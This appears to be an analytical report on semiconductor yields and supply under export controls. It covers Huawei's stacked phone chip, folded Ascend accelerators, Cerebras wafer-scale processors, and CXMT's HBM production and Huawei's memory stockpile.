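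Huawei says that, at equal performance, the new chip's AI processor uses 66 per cent less power than its predecessor's, its graphics processor 58 per cent less and its fast cores 41 per cent less. The top clock speed rose from 2.75 to 3.1 GHz. Much of the power saving comes from lower voltage. TechSoda reports a drop from 1.1 to 0.9 volts, which alone would save 33 per cent because switching energy varies with the square of the voltage. *Huawei launches high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip, boosting flagship mobile phone performance* (Li and Ma, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, reports Huawei's claim of a 42 per cent gain in performance, but that figure is for the whole phone, so it is weaker evidence about the chip.

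Huawei says that transistor density rose from 155 to 238 million per mm², but it counts both layers against the area of one. Each layer averages 119 million, less than the 155 million Huawei reports for the old single-layer chip. The two dies together use 241 mm² of silicon, against about 140 for the Kirin 9030 Pro. Stacking therefore fits more transistors into a package without getting more from each wafer. Ahmad and Wagner make a similar objection to Huawei's roadmap. They calculate that, by the same method, AMD's MI450X accelerator would reach 460 million per mm² in 2026, while their adjusted figure for Huawei's 2031 target is 295 million.

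Nobody outside the companies knows the yield. IT之家 notes that Huawei uses the chip only in its most expensive models and infers that few of the finished packages may work. The October phone range fits this inference, since Chu (2026), in *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones*, reports that only the Mate 90 Pro Max has the 9050 Pro, while the Mate 90 and Mate 90 Pro have other Kirin chips. But phone makers often reserve their best chip for their best phone, so this is weak evidence of low yield.

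### Can the method work for an accelerator?

Epoch AI expects the first folded Ascend, the 990, in 2030, and explains the wait with a calculation. If 70 per cent of 137 mm² phone dies work, then 12 per cent of 800 mm² dies made on the same process would work. If Huawei stacked dies without testing them first, about half of the phone stacks would work, but only about 1 per cent of the stacks of large dies.

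The arithmetic is correct under the Poisson model. A yield of 70 per cent at 137 mm² implies a defect density of 0.26 per cm². At that density, the yield is 12.5 per cent for one 800 mm² die and 1.6 per cent for a pair, before any bonding failures. Stacking two untested dies has the same effect on yield as joining them side by side, since both have to be free of defects.

Testing the dies first makes a great difference to large dies and not much to small ones.

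| Die area | Dies that work | Blind stacks that work | Dies used per good stack, blind | Dies used per good stack, tested first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 137 mm² | 70% | 49% | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| 400 mm² | 35% | 12% | 16 | 5.7 |
| 800 mm² | 12% | 1.6% | 129 | 16 |

Whether Huawei can test dies first and bond only the good ones depends on the bonding method. In wafer-to-wafer bonding, a machine fuses two whole wafers before they are cut, so each die is bonded to whichever die lies opposite it, good or bad. In die-to-wafer bonding, the manufacturer cuts up one wafer, tests its dies and bonds only the good ones to good dies on the other wafer. TechSoda says that Huawei has prioritized wafer-to-wafer bonding, and Epoch AI agrees that LogicFolding depends on it most, although they disagree about whether export rules cover die-to-wafer machines. Bonding dies without selecting the good ones wastes a tolerable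 amount of silicon with phone dies, but would waste far too much with accelerator dies unless something else raised the yield.

Folding also makes dies harder to test. A die that holds half of every core cannot run a program until it is joined to the other half, so the manufacturer has to test the pieces separately or add circuits just for testing. As Huawei divides a core more finely between layers, it gains more speed but has more difficulty knowing whether a die is good.

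Still, 1 per cent is too pessimistic a forecast because it assumes that flaws fall evenly. Under the negative binomial model with α = 2, the figure is nearly 5 per cent. Matching the patterns of flaws on the two wafers would also help. In the earlier example, 82 per cent of dies work on the clean half of a wafer and 17 per cent on the dirty half. If the clean halves of two such wafers face each other, 35 per cent of the stacks work, compared with 24 per cent under random pairing.

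Harvesting would help far more. Epoch AI's calculation counts only perfect dies, but a folded accelerator could run with its faulty cores switched off, like any other. Two stacked 665 mm² dies at D = 0.25 have on average as many flaws as one such die at D = 0.5, so the 25-core example from the previous section still applies. Only 3.6 per cent of the stacks would be perfect, but 26 per cent would have at least 20 working cores. SMIC also has until 2030 to reduce its defect density. At D = 0.1, a fifth of blind stacks of 800 mm² dies would be perfect, as would almost half of those made from 400 mm² dies.

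Heat may be a harder limit than yield. Epoch AI estimates that a phone chip uses perhaps 10 watts and an Ascend uses hundreds. A 121 mm² phone chip using 10 watts produces 0.08 watts per mm², while an 800 mm² accelerator using 400 watts would produce 0.5, six times as much. Stacking the same circuits in two layers on half the area would double that unless power use fell, and the heat of one layer has to pass through the other to reach the cooler. Supplying electricity is also difficult. At 0.9 volts, 400 watts requires more than 400 amperes, and the upper die's share has to come up through the lower die.

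In Huawei's phone results, the fast cores use 59 per cent of the old power in what TechSoda gives as 62.5 per cent of the old area, so each square millimetre gives off about as much heat as before. But this comparison holds performance constant. A company building an accelerator would want to use the power savings for more speed, which would bring back much of the heat. Mishty and Sadi considered only two layers in their designs, to avoid failures from high temperatures, while Huawei hopes eventually to have three or more.

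Stacked logic also needs more data but has no more edge for connecting memory. Huawei proposes bonding memory directly above or below the logic, which causes further yield losses.

China starts with some advantages. Epoch AI notes that companies such as JCET have decades of packaging experience, and that the memory maker YMTC already uses hybrid bonding in its products. Phone chips could give Huawei the production volume it needs to improve its bonding. But memory runs cooler than logic and tolerates more defects, and a chip used only in the most expensive phones provides less practice than one used in every phone.

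Nvidia will probably stack dies before Huawei does. Its Feynman generation, due in 2028, will reportedly use stacked dies made on TSMC's 1.6 nm-class process. Epoch AI estimates that two such layers would hold over 500 million transistors per square millimetre of footprint, against 137 million for the unstacked Ascend 970 of the same year. That assumes both layers use the newest process, which is uncertain. If Nvidia instead put a newer die on top of an older one, as AMD does, the gap would be smaller. When the folded Ascend arrives in 2030, Nvidia will lose the advantage of having a second layer, but each of its layers will still hold about twice as many transistors per square millimetre as Huawei's.

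## Processors the size of a whole wafer

Chipmakers usually cut a wafer into dies and, when they want a larger processor, join some of the dies together at extra cost. Cerebras instead makes its Wafer-Scale Engine as a single square of silicon measuring 46,225 mm², about the largest square that a 300 mm wafer can hold and 57 times the size of an H100 die. TSMC makes the current design, the WSE-3, on its 5 nm process. The chip has about 970,000 cores, with 900,000 of them available to customers.

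No foundry could make such a chip without flaws. At a defect density of 0.1 per cm², the chance of a perfect one under the Poisson model is exp(−46), or about one in 10²⁰. Every Wafer-Scale Engine therefore has to work despite dozens of defects. If the same design could work despite hundreds, defect density might matter little to a foundry with a poor process.

### How the wafer works around its flaws

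A lithography machine cannot expose 46,225 mm² at once, so TSMC prints a grid of 84 identical regions, each about the size of a large ordinary die. Foundries normally leave a narrow strip, called the scribe line, between neighbouring dies so that a saw can cut them apart. According to WikiChip Fuse's *A Look at Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine*, Cerebras worked with TSMC to run wires across these strips by overlapping the exposures on either side. The wires are less than a millimetre long, and sending a signal across one takes about a tenth of the energy needed to send it between separate chips. All the cores on the wafer form a single mesh, in which each core passes data to its neighbours.

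Each core is tiny, about 0.05 mm², and has its own memory. When a test finds a dead core, a nearby spare takes over its work, and spare links reconnect the mesh around the gap. The spares stay off where nothing is broken, so every wafer gives software the same regular grid.

In *Cerebras WSE-3*, Lal reconstructs this scheme from a Cerebras white paper and simulates it. In this version, each of the 84 regions has 68 columns of 170 cores, and software needs only 158 cores in each column, which leaves 12 spares. If the 40th core in a column is dead, a longer link joins the 39th core to the 41st, and the 41st and every core below it take over the job of the core above, which uses up one spare. Extra links to the columns on either side keep the rows connected, although the rows no longer line up exactly.

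Under Lal's basic settings, repair fails if a column has more than 12 dead cores. It also fails if two dead cores in a column are next to each other, because the longer links can skip only one. Either failure scraps the whole wafer, since the wafer is a single product.

### The same arithmetic on a worse process

Cerebras estimates its losses using TSMC's reported density of 0.1 defects per cm². At that density the processor has about 46 defects, and if each one disables a core, the dead cores cover just over 2 mm². The table extends this estimate to worse processes, and its last column applies Lal's rules. At D = 0.5, a given core has about a 0.022 per cent chance of being hit, and the wafer has about 965,000 pairs of neighbouring cores in the same column. On average, both cores are dead in 0.047 of these pairs, so about exp(−0.047), or 95 per cent, of wafers have no such pair and are repairable.

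| Defect density | Defects on the processor | Area of dead cores | Repairable wafers, Lal's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| D = 0.1 | 46 | 2.3 mm² | 99.8% |
| D = 0.25 | 116 | 5.8 mm² | 99% |
| D = 0.5 | 231 | 12 mm² | 95% |
| D = 1 | 462 | 23 mm² | 83% |

The area lost to defects grows in proportion to the defect density, but it is so small that the growth hardly matters. At D = 0.5, dead cores take up 0.03 per cent of the processor, whereas only 4 to 14 per cent of 665 mm² dies made on the same process would be free of defects. The 70,000 spare cores would outnumber the defects by 300 to one.

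Cerebras uses its figures to argue that an H100 loses 164 times as much silicon to defects as its own chip does. The ratio follows from the assumptions, but it says little about cost. By Cerebras's own count, a wafer full of H100 dies loses 361 mm², which is only 0.6 per cent of their area. Both companies switch off far more than that on purpose, about 7 per cent of the cores on the WSE-3 and 8 per cent on the flagship H100. The square shape costs Cerebras more than defects do. It counts 72 H100 dies on a wafer, with a total area of 58,600 mm², so its own processor uses about a fifth less of each wafer. (The usual formula gives 63 dies, which would reduce the difference to a tenth.)

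### Faults that spare cores cannot absorb

All of this assumes that defects are small, isolated and inside a core. Clustering raises the yield of ordinary dies by leaving more of them free of defects, but a wafer-scale processor is a single die, so a cluster is the worst case for Cerebras. In Lal's layout each core is about 0.18 mm tall, so a 0.2 mm scratch running down a column would disable at least two neighbouring cores and, under the basic rules, the whole wafer. Links that can skip two or three disabled cores would handle such a scratch, but not a splash of photoresist several millimetres wide.

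Some circuits may also have no spare. A short circuit between the power supply and ground can disable everything that shares the supply, and a fault in the wiring that distributes the clock signal can stop a large area. Cerebras says designers can make circuits outside the cores fault-tolerant "in their own way", but it does not say how much of its own chip those circuits cover.

The effect of these faults on yield depends on the fraction that cannot be repaired. If a wafer has N defects and a fraction f of them cannot be repaired, the Poisson model gives a yield of exp(−fN).

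| Defects beyond repair | D = 0.1 | D = 0.25 | D = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 89% | 79% |
| 1 in 200 | 79% | 56% | 31% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 31% | 10% |

Defect density matters a great deal again in the bottom row. A foundry at D = 0.1 could tolerate one in 200 defects being fatal, but a foundry at D = 0.5 would need to cut that share to one in 1,000 to reach the same yield. It would also lose an entire processed wafer with each failure.

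Systematic faults and slow transistors are a separate problem. If a wiring pattern that prints badly spoils one core in a thousand, the wafer has 970 dead cores, well within its supply of spares. But some of them will be neighbours, and under Lal's basic rules only 38 per cent of wafers would be repairable. If the links could skip two dead cores, nearly all wafers would be. Transistor speed also varies across a wafer, often between the centre and the rim. A company that sells separate dies can sort them into grades, but Cerebras has to make the whole wafer meet one specification, either by slowing it down or by switching off the slow cores.

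The number of spare cores suggests that these problems are real. The first Wafer-Scale Engine had 1 to 1.5 per cent extra cores, according to WikiChip Fuse. The WSE-3 has about 7 per cent, or 1,500 spares for each expected defect, which is more than random defects can explain. Some of the extra spares may exist because repair works by whole rows, which gives every column the same number of spares whether it needs them or not, but slow cores and clusters of defects are probably also reasons.

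Cerebras has disclosed little about its actual yields. AnandTech's *Cerebras Unveils Wafer Scale Engine Two (WSE2)* put "100% yield" in its headline. Cerebras's later article on defects claims only yields comparable to those of ordinary chips, and concedes that a cluster of defects could disable a whole processor. In the prospectus for its share sale, Cerebras (2026) told investors that the yield on its wafers "is variable" and that it has to allow for some waste when it orders them. Companies have reason to be cautious in a prospectus, so this does not mean that yields are poor. But nobody outside the company can check its yield calculations against actual results, even on one of the cleanest manufacturing processes in the world.

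### Trilogy Systems

An earlier company, Trilogy Systems, failed at wafer-scale integration even though it had planned for defects. Gene Amdahl, the chief architect of IBM's System/360 mainframe, started it in 1979 to build faster mainframes. *Wafer Scale*, an article in the computing-history newsletter The Chip Letter, describes a planned chip 6 cm on a side with 300 to 400 expected defects. That is 8 to 11 defects per cm², many times worse than any plausible figure for SMIC. Trilogy planned to build three copies of each circuit and use a majority vote to override a faulty copy.

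IEEE Spectrum's *Cerebras's Giant Chip Will Smash Deep Learning's Speed Barrier* states that Trilogy had no way of handling manufacturing errors. The company's patents contradict this, and so does Amdahl's own account in Amdahl and Anderson (2007), *Computer Architecture and Amdahl's Law*. Amdahl instead blames Trilogy's decision to build its own factory, where heavy rain delayed the clean room while costs mounted, and a series of technical problems. Engineers lost time on the software that laid out the wiring, on depositing enough metal to carry the power, and on bonding the chip to its carrier. They solved those problems, but they did not stop etching fluids from leaking through the layers of wiring. Amdahl estimated that fixing the leak would take about 24 months, which was about as long as Trilogy's money would last, leaving nothing for selling the product.

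Making three copies of a circuit protects well against a stray particle but much less well against a leaky manufacturing process, which can weaken all three. Amdahl said in hindsight that it would have been better to pay an established chipmaker to work out the unusual manufacturing steps. Cerebras took roughly that approach by working with TSMC, which already had a mature process.

### What a 7 nm version could do

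A sanctioned foundry would have a strong motive to try making wafer-sized processors, because the Wafer-Scale Engine needs no HBM, Huawei's likely bottleneck. Its memory sits inside the cores. According to Cerebras's prospectus, the WSE-3 has a memory bandwidth of 21 petabytes a second, 2,625 times that of Nvidia's B200 package. The company claims this lets it generate answers up to 15 times as fast as leading GPU systems.

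The method also does not require EUV. Cerebras has made wafer-scale processors on three generations of TSMC's process technology, and the second used the 7 nm family, which TSMC first mass-produced with DUV alone.

| Processor | Launched | TSMC process | Active cores | On-chip memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WSE-1 | 2019 | 16 nm | 400,000 | 18 GB |
| WSE-2 | 2021 | 7 nm | 850,000 | 40 GB |
| WSE-3 | 2024 | 5 nm | 900,000 | 44 GB |
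| WSE-3 Turbo | 2026 | 5 nm | 900,000 | 44 GB |

An older process reduces both memory and speed, but going back from 5 nm to 7 nm reduces memory only slightly. The 7 nm WSE-2 had 4 GB less than the 5 nm WSE-3. Going back to 16 nm would more than halve the capacity.

Gwennap's *Cerebras Dives Into WSE Architecture* puts the WSE-2's speed at 7,500 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Huawei's Ascend 910C, also a 7 nm-class product, performs about 780 trillion. If 20 per cent of a wafer's 80 Ascend dies are good and three-quarters of the packages work, the wafer yields six 910Cs, with a combined speed of about 4,700 trillion. At a die yield of 40 per cent, it yields twelve, with 9,400 trillion. A Chinese WSE-2 would therefore do more arithmetic per wafer than the 910C only if die yields were near the bottom of the reported range and most of the wafer-scale processors worked. The comparison also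 assumes that SMIC could match the chip speed and density that TSMC achieved. The great advantage of a wafer-scale processor would be that it needs no HBM, whereas twelve 910Cs need 96 stacks.

Wafer-scale processors have little memory for their size. The WSE-3's 44 GB is about a third of the memory on one Ascend 950PR. A model with a trillion parameters, stored as 4-bit numbers, takes up 500 GB. Four 950PRs could hold it, and their eight compute dies would come from about a quarter of a wafer even at D = 0.5. Holding it in on-chip memory at the WSE-2's capacity would take 13 wafers, with no room left for users' data. Those 13 wafers would be much faster than the four Ascends, but a country short of advanced wafers would need a good reason to use them this way.

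Cerebras has worked around this limit by combining wafers. The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system* reports that the WSE-3 Turbo of 2026 has the same memory, core count and process as its predecessor. The new CS-4 system gets to 132 GB by using three wafers. It has to store most of a larger model's parameters outside the wafers and load them as needed. ServeTheHome puts its external bandwidth at 900 GB a second, so one pass through a 500 GB model takes more than half a second. That may be acceptable in training, where a single pass serves a large batch of examples, but it is far too slow for a chatbot, which needs a pass for every word.

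### Power, cooling and assembly

Cerebras' *The Future of AI is Wafer Scale* (2026) rates the WSE-3 Turbo at 250 petaflops and calls this 56 times the speed of Nvidia's B300. The figure counts operations that the chip skips because one of the numbers is zero, so the real advantage depends on how many zeros a model's data contains. Cerebras rated its own previous chip at 125 petaflops on the same basis. In ServeTheHome's figures, arithmetic, memory bandwidth and mesh bandwidth per wafer all double on an unchanged design, which suggests that Cerebras doubled the clock speed. ServeTheHome also describes the new chip as more power-hungry. If both are true, the old chip's speed was limited by how much power Cerebras could supply to the wafer and how much heat it could remove, rather than by lithography.

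Supplying power and removing heat are both hard at this size. Gwennap puts the maximum power of the WSE-2's system at 23 kilowatts. If two-thirds of that reached the wafer at 0.9 volts, the current would be about 17,000 amperes. A circuit board has too little copper to carry this sideways from the edges of the wafer to the middle, so Cerebras sends the current through the board at right angles to the wafer. A water-cooled plate on the wafer's other face removes the heat.

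The silicon and the board also expand by different amounts as they warm. Silicon grows by about 3 millionths of its length for each degree, and a typical circuit board by about 15 millionths. Over 215 mm, a rise of 50 degrees produces a difference of 0.13 mm, enough to crack the wafer or break its connections if the two were joined rigidly. Cerebras designed a flexible connector to join them. Cerebras' slides, *Building a Wafer-Scale Deep Learning Chip*, add that traditional assembly methods do not work at this scale, so the company had to invent its own tools.

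Opinions differ on how much of this would be hard for a Chinese company. Computer History Museum's *The Biggest Chip In the World* says that Cerebras mostly uses existing manufacturing processes with slight changes, and that its real achievement was supplying the wafer with power, cooling and communications. If so, SMIC has less to learn than Huawei, though Huawei already builds large liquid-cooled systems. Cerebras's prospectus suggests the foundry's part is harder, saying that a move from TSMC to another foundry would require new proprietary processes. Cerebras took about four years from its founding in 2015 to produce its first chip, with TSMC's help, but an imitator would start out knowing that a wafer-sized chip can be made.

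### What Chinese teams have built

The best-known Chinese project is the "Big Chip" of the Institute of Computing Technology, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Its first version, Zhejiang, joins 16 chiplets of 16 cores each, for 256 cores. RISC-V International's *China researchers report 256 core, chiplet-based processor* (2024) gives the chiplets' process as 22 nm, several generations behind SMIC's best. South China Morning Post gives the total area as thousands of square millimetres, so the processor is large but far smaller than a full wafer.

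The researchers say the design could grow to 100 chiplets and 1,600 cores, but this is only a proposal. Tom's Hardware's *China planning 1,600-core chips that use an entire wafer* says the researchers are exploring the wafer-scale version. According to The Next Platform, it is unclear how the 100 chiplets would be arranged or what kind of memory they would use. The cores are also general-purpose processors, unlike the arithmetic-heavy cores of an AI accelerator.

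*DarwinWafer* (2025) presents a working system of 64 chiplets on a wafer-sized silicon interposer, 300 mm across. The chiplets are Darwin3 chips from Zhejiang University, which imitate the brief electrical pulses of nerve cells and are not designed for mainstream AI models. The team had to deal with wafer warping, and it connected the interposer to its board with spring-loaded pins so that the two could be separated. This is useful practice in wafer-level assembly, but the system draws only 100 watts, less than 0.5% of the power of Cerebras's 7 nm machine, so it hardly tests power delivery or cooling.

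Unlike Cerebras's design, both Chinese designs place small, separately made chiplets on an interposer, so the manufacturer can start from known good dies and needs no elaborate repair scheme inside the silicon. Assembly becomes the weak point. At 97.2 per cent per attachment, the success rate implied by the Ascend 910C's packaging yield, only 16 per cent of 64-chiplet wafers and 6 per cent of 100-chiplet wafers would have every chiplet attached properly. The designers would have to let the processor run with a few chiplets missing, so it would still need to route around faults, but between chiplets.

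In May 2026 Cerebras still described its processor as the only commercial one of its kind. Chinese companies are putting most of their effort into other designs. Hsiao (2026) reports in *China's AI sector pivots to system-level "super-nodes" as chip curbs bite* that the main theme of Shanghai's AI conference that July was linking thousands of domestic processors into single systems. Those processors come in ordinary packages, and most of them still need HBM.

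## High-bandwidth memory and its own yield problem

Most leading accelerators, apart from Cerebras's, need HBM as well as logic dies, and salvaging faulty logic dies does not increase the supply of HBM. HBM also has its own yield problem, because each stack contains eight or twelve thin dies, and the manufacturer has to get all of them and the joints between them right.

### Why accelerators need so much bandwidth

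A language model answers a question in two stages. In prefill, the accelerator processes the whole prompt at once. In decode, it generates the reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For every new token, it has to read from memory the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) and the KV cache (intermediate results from the conversation so far). Memory bandwidth therefore limits most language-model serving more than arithmetic does, as Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025) explain in *Scaling the Memory Wall*.

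A model with 200 billion weights stored as 4-bit numbers takes up 100 GB. If it uses every weight for every token, each token needs about 400 billion operations, which an Ascend 950 would finish in 0.2 milliseconds at its rated 2 petaflops. Reading the 100 GB from memory would take 25 milliseconds at the 950DT's speed of 4 terabytes a second. With a single user, the arithmetic circuits would therefore sit idle more than 99 per cent of the time.

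Bandwidth is the number of data wires multiplied by the speed of each. According to the Tom's Hardware article *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*, a stack of HBM3E, the generation before the newest, has 1,024 data wires, each running at up to 9.6 gigabits a second, for a total of about 1.2 terabytes a second. An ordinary desktop memory module has 64 data wires. HBM has so many wires that they have to be short, and the memory must therefore sit right at the edge of the logic die. Designers usually need two of the die's four edges for links to other chips, so memory makers fit more memory into the remaining space by stacking dies on top of one another.

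### How a stack is made

HBM starts as DRAM, the standard main memory in computers, which stores each bit as a charge in a tiny capacitor. The factory lays out billions of these cells in rows and columns and adds spares of both. For HBM it must also etch thousands of deep holes into each die and fill them with copper. These vertical connections, called through-silicon vias, carry power and data up the stack, but they take up a lot of space. SK Hynix, the market leader, fits 0.16 gigabits into a square millimetre of its HBM3, compared with 0.296 in a comparable ordinary DRAM, so HBM uses almost twice as much silicon per bit before yield losses.

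The factory then glues the wafer to a carrier and grinds it from the back to a thickness of around 50 micrometres, about a fifteenth of the original, to expose the vias. It adds solder bumps, cuts the wafer into dies and stacks eight or twelve of them on a base die, which handles communication with the accelerator.

Manufacturers bond the dies in two main ways. Samsung and Micron press and heat each die into place in turn, with a film between the layers. SK Hynix melts all the joints at once and fills the gaps with a liquid compound that hardens. Zakaria explains in *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* that the second method is faster and sheds heat better, but does less to keep the thin dies from warping. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is reportedly adopting the second method.

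### How the losses multiply

Stacking losses multiply as packaging losses do, so if each layer succeeds with probability p, a stack of n layers works with probability pⁿ.

| Success per layer | 8 layers | 12 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 89% |
| 95% | 66% | 54% |
| 85% | 27% | 14% |

A maker with a 95 per cent yield on each layer is only four points behind one at 99 per cent, but in a 12-layer stack the gap grows to 35 points. Real yields for tall stacks are probably lower than the formula suggests. *Scaling the Memory Wall* notes that a slight tilt, harmless in one layer, can add up over several layers and ruin the stack.

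The formula assumes that the maker stacks only known good dies. If only 30 per cent of the dies worked and the maker stacked them untested, about one eight-layer stack in 15,000 would have eight good dies.

Manufacturers can repair many DRAM dies before stacking by using spare rows and columns. Suppose a die has on average two defects, 1.6 of them among the memory cells and 0.4 in the surrounding circuits. Under the Poisson model, only 14 per cent of dies have no defects. If the spares can fix up to four defects among the cells, the yield rises to 65 per cent. More spares would add almost nothing, because a third of the dies have a defect in the surrounding circuits, which the spares cannot fix. Shared circuitry limits the yield of logic dies in the same way.

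Some repairs are possible after stacking. HBM has spare data lanes that can replace a broken connection, and a maker can keep a few spare rows for cells that fail during assembly. But a stack has no spare layer to replace a die that cracked during thinning or lost its power supply, and nobody can take the stack apart once the filling has set. Wccftech's *HBM Manufacturers Witnesses Low Yield Rates* reports that a single defective die forces makers to discard the whole stack.

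### What CXMT's reported yields measure

In October 2026, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that 20 to 30 per cent of CXMT's HBM3E "chips" were usable, against about 70 per cent at SK Hynix (Popa 2026, *CXMT to start AI memory production*). "Chips" could mean dies or finished stacks, and the difference is large. If 25 per cent of the dies worked and CXMT then lost 30 per cent of its stacks, only 17.5 per cent of the silicon it started with would end up in finished stacks.

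The figure more likely covers the whole process. HardverFokusz.hu's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026), an article on a small Hungarian hardware site, puts CXMT's yield at about 30 per cent for making the dies, 70 per cent for stacking them and 20 per cent overall. The first two multiply to 21 per cent, so the numbers are consistent, though the article gives no source for the split. The split also fits the view in *Scaling the Memory Wall* that across the industry HBM loses more yield in making the dies than in stacking them, because it is hard to deliver enough power through the vias.

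On these figures, CXMT has to process about 38 DRAM dies for each working eight-layer stack (8 ÷ 0.21), while SK Hynix needs about 11 if its 70 per cent figure is also an overall yield. TrendForce (2024) put CXMT's yield on DDR5, the current standard memory for PCs and servers, at about 80 per cent. This much higher yield suggests that CXMT's low HBM yield comes more from what HBM adds, such as the vias, than from the DRAM itself.

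The newest estimates disagree again. 장 (2026), in *中 메모리 추격 빨라졌다…CXMT, 예상 깨고 HBM3E 수율 40%*, reports that Morgan Stanley believes CXMT began mass production in November 2026 at a yield of about 40 per cent. Two days earlier, Nomura had estimated about 25 per cent and specified that this was after final testing, which suggests the figure is for finished stacks. Both could be right if Morgan Stanley's figure covers only the dies and about 63 per cent of stacks survive assembly, but neither bank is known to have said so.

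Chinese industry sources expect yields of 50 to 70 per cent by the second quarter of 2027. In support, Chinese media cite reports that Samsung and SK Hynix had yields of only 10 to 20 per cent when they began making HBM3E in 2024. The SK Hynix figure is hard to believe, because the company said in May 2024 that its yield was close to 80 per cent, according to TrendForce.

### How far the controls explain the low yield

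Much of what holds CXMT back seems to be inexperience. Zakaria finds that Chinese toolmakers can already supply the equipment for etching vias, and that the insulating material in CXMT's newer transistors has caused trouble mainly because the recipe is difficult. SK Hynix and a Japanese supplier spent several years developing the compound that fills the gaps between stacked chips, and the supplier sells it to nobody else. CXMT has to go through the same process with a different supplier, and no change in American rules would shorten it.

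Sources disagree about whether export controls cover bonding machines. Zakaria and Epoch AI say they don't. Patel and colleagues say that the best Korean machines for HBM3 are restricted, but that older ones can do the job more slowly at little extra cost. Either way, the controls don't seem to block bonding. They may matter more for the machines that fill the vias, which Epoch AI lists as controlled. Hess (2026), in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*, also mentions restrictions on critical equipment as a reason for China's shortage.

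Zakaria expects the controls to hurt more in later generations. CXMT can probably stretch DUV lithography far enough to make DRAM for HBM4, but the generation after that would be very difficult without EUV. That later generation would also need a base die made on an advanced logic process, so its output would also depend on SMIC's yields.

CXMT's HBM3E is already behind in speed. One of Reuters's sources said that in tests it performed closer to SK Hynix's older HBM3. Under the HBM3 standard, each wire carries 6.4 gigabits a second, which gives 0.8 terabytes a second per stack. If CXMT's stacks ran at that speed, the four on a 950DT would provide 3.3 terabytes a second instead of the advertised 4.

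### How many stacks CXMT can make

Patel and colleagues forecast in 2025 that CXMT would make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for at most 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. Epoch AI's model implies about 1.4 million. Epoch AI assumes that 240,000 of the 950DTs made in 2026 will use Chinese memory, with four stacks each. The 1.4 million figure also allows for its packaging yield of 80 per cent and the share of stacks it assigns to other customers.

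A rough estimate from wafer counts gives a similar answer. According to SemiAnalysis estimates cited by Epoch AI, CXMT was starting 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 and should reach 30,000 by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI allows five months from starting a wafer to finishing an accelerator, so the wafers for 2026's output were started between August 2025 and July 2026. If CXMT held steady at 5,000 a month until the new year and then grew evenly, it started about 111,000 wafers in that period. Each wafer holds around 500 dies of 125 mm², enough for about 63 eight-layer stacks.

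CXMT would then have made 7 million stacks at a perfect yield, and 1.4 to 2.1 million usable ones at a yield of 20 to 30 per cent. To meet an estimate of 7 million usable stacks for 2026, it would need near-perfect yields or far more wafers.

The same calculation for 2027 gives about 385,000 wafers, or 6 million stacks at a yield of 25 per cent and 12 million at 50 per cent. Output depends on the number of wafers multiplied by the yield, so improving both could quickly ease a shortage that looks crippling in 2026. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Chinese supply makes available to Huawei, and 11 times as much in 2028.

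CXMT has enough wafers to expand HBM production faster, since HBM takes only about 9 per cent of its DRAM wafers. But to make HBM on an ordinary DRAM line, it must add tools for vias and bumps, and it also needs a plant to stack the dies. 장 reports that CXMT's 17.1 billion yuan HBM packaging plant in Shanghai has slipped from mid-2026 to the end of the year. Materials have also caused delays. Mujtaba wrote in *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* that CXMT had enough materials for HBM3 samples but not for mass production.

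Other Chinese firms are smaller or further behind. Epoch AI models XMC, a memory maker tied to Huawei, as producing a tenth as much as CXMT. YMTC, which makes storage chips, was still preparing to enter the DRAM market in September 2025, according to TrendForce's *China's NAND Giant YMTC Reportedly Moves into HBM Using TSV* (2025).

### The foreign stockpile

Until 2026, Huawei relied on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The United States announced its HBM controls on 2 December 2024, after months of press coverage had warned buyers, and required full compliance by 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung supplied 11.4 million stacks directly to China, 7 million of them between those two dates. Other suppliers and routes brought the total to 13 million.

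Epoch AI's accounting shows why the stockpile should run out in 2026. It assumes that Huawei received 80 per cent of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million. In late 2024 and 2025, Huawei used some of them to make about 300,000 Ascend 910Bs, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs, with eight each. Those chips contain 6.1 million stacks, but making them would have used 7.6 million if a fifth of packages failed. That leaves 2.8 million, enough for 280,000 more 910Cs at the same failure rate.

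If these assumptions are right, failed packages destroyed about 1.5 million stacks, roughly as many as CXMT was likely to make in all of 2026. Huawei may have salvaged some of them.

It is uncertain when the stockpile of high-bandwidth memory will run out. Patel and colleagues had expected a shortage by the end of 2025. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to last longer, partly because it includes smuggled memory, which it estimates at enough for 150,000 910Cs in 2025 and 80,000 950DTs in 2026. It calls these estimates highly speculative.

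The leftover stacks are also of limited use. Most are HBM2E, an older type that holds 16 GB, but the smaller 950DT needs four 24 GB stacks. Epoch AI therefore expects Huawei to use the leftover stacks in more 910Cs.

Rising prices suggest the shortage is real. Popa reports that Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese designers raised their AI chip prices by 20 to 50 per cent in September 2026 as memory costs rose.

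### An accelerator without HBM

Huawei has also designed around the shortage. Its Ascend 950PR has 128 GB of memory, the same as the older 910C, but half the bandwidth, at 1.6 terabytes a second. Huawei gave the memory its own brand name, but Epoch AI thinks it resembles LPDDR, the low-power memory in phones and laptops. In what appears to be a photograph of the chip, the memory modules sit too far from the compute dies to be HBM. LPDDR needs no through-silicon vias, and CXMT already makes it in volume.

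Huawei aims the 950PR at prefill because HBM would hardly make prefill faster. With the 200-billion-weight model from earlier, a prompt of 10,000 tokens needs about 4,000 trillion operations, which take two seconds at the chip's rated speed. The chip has to read the weights only about once for the whole prompt, which takes 0.06 seconds even with the slower memory.

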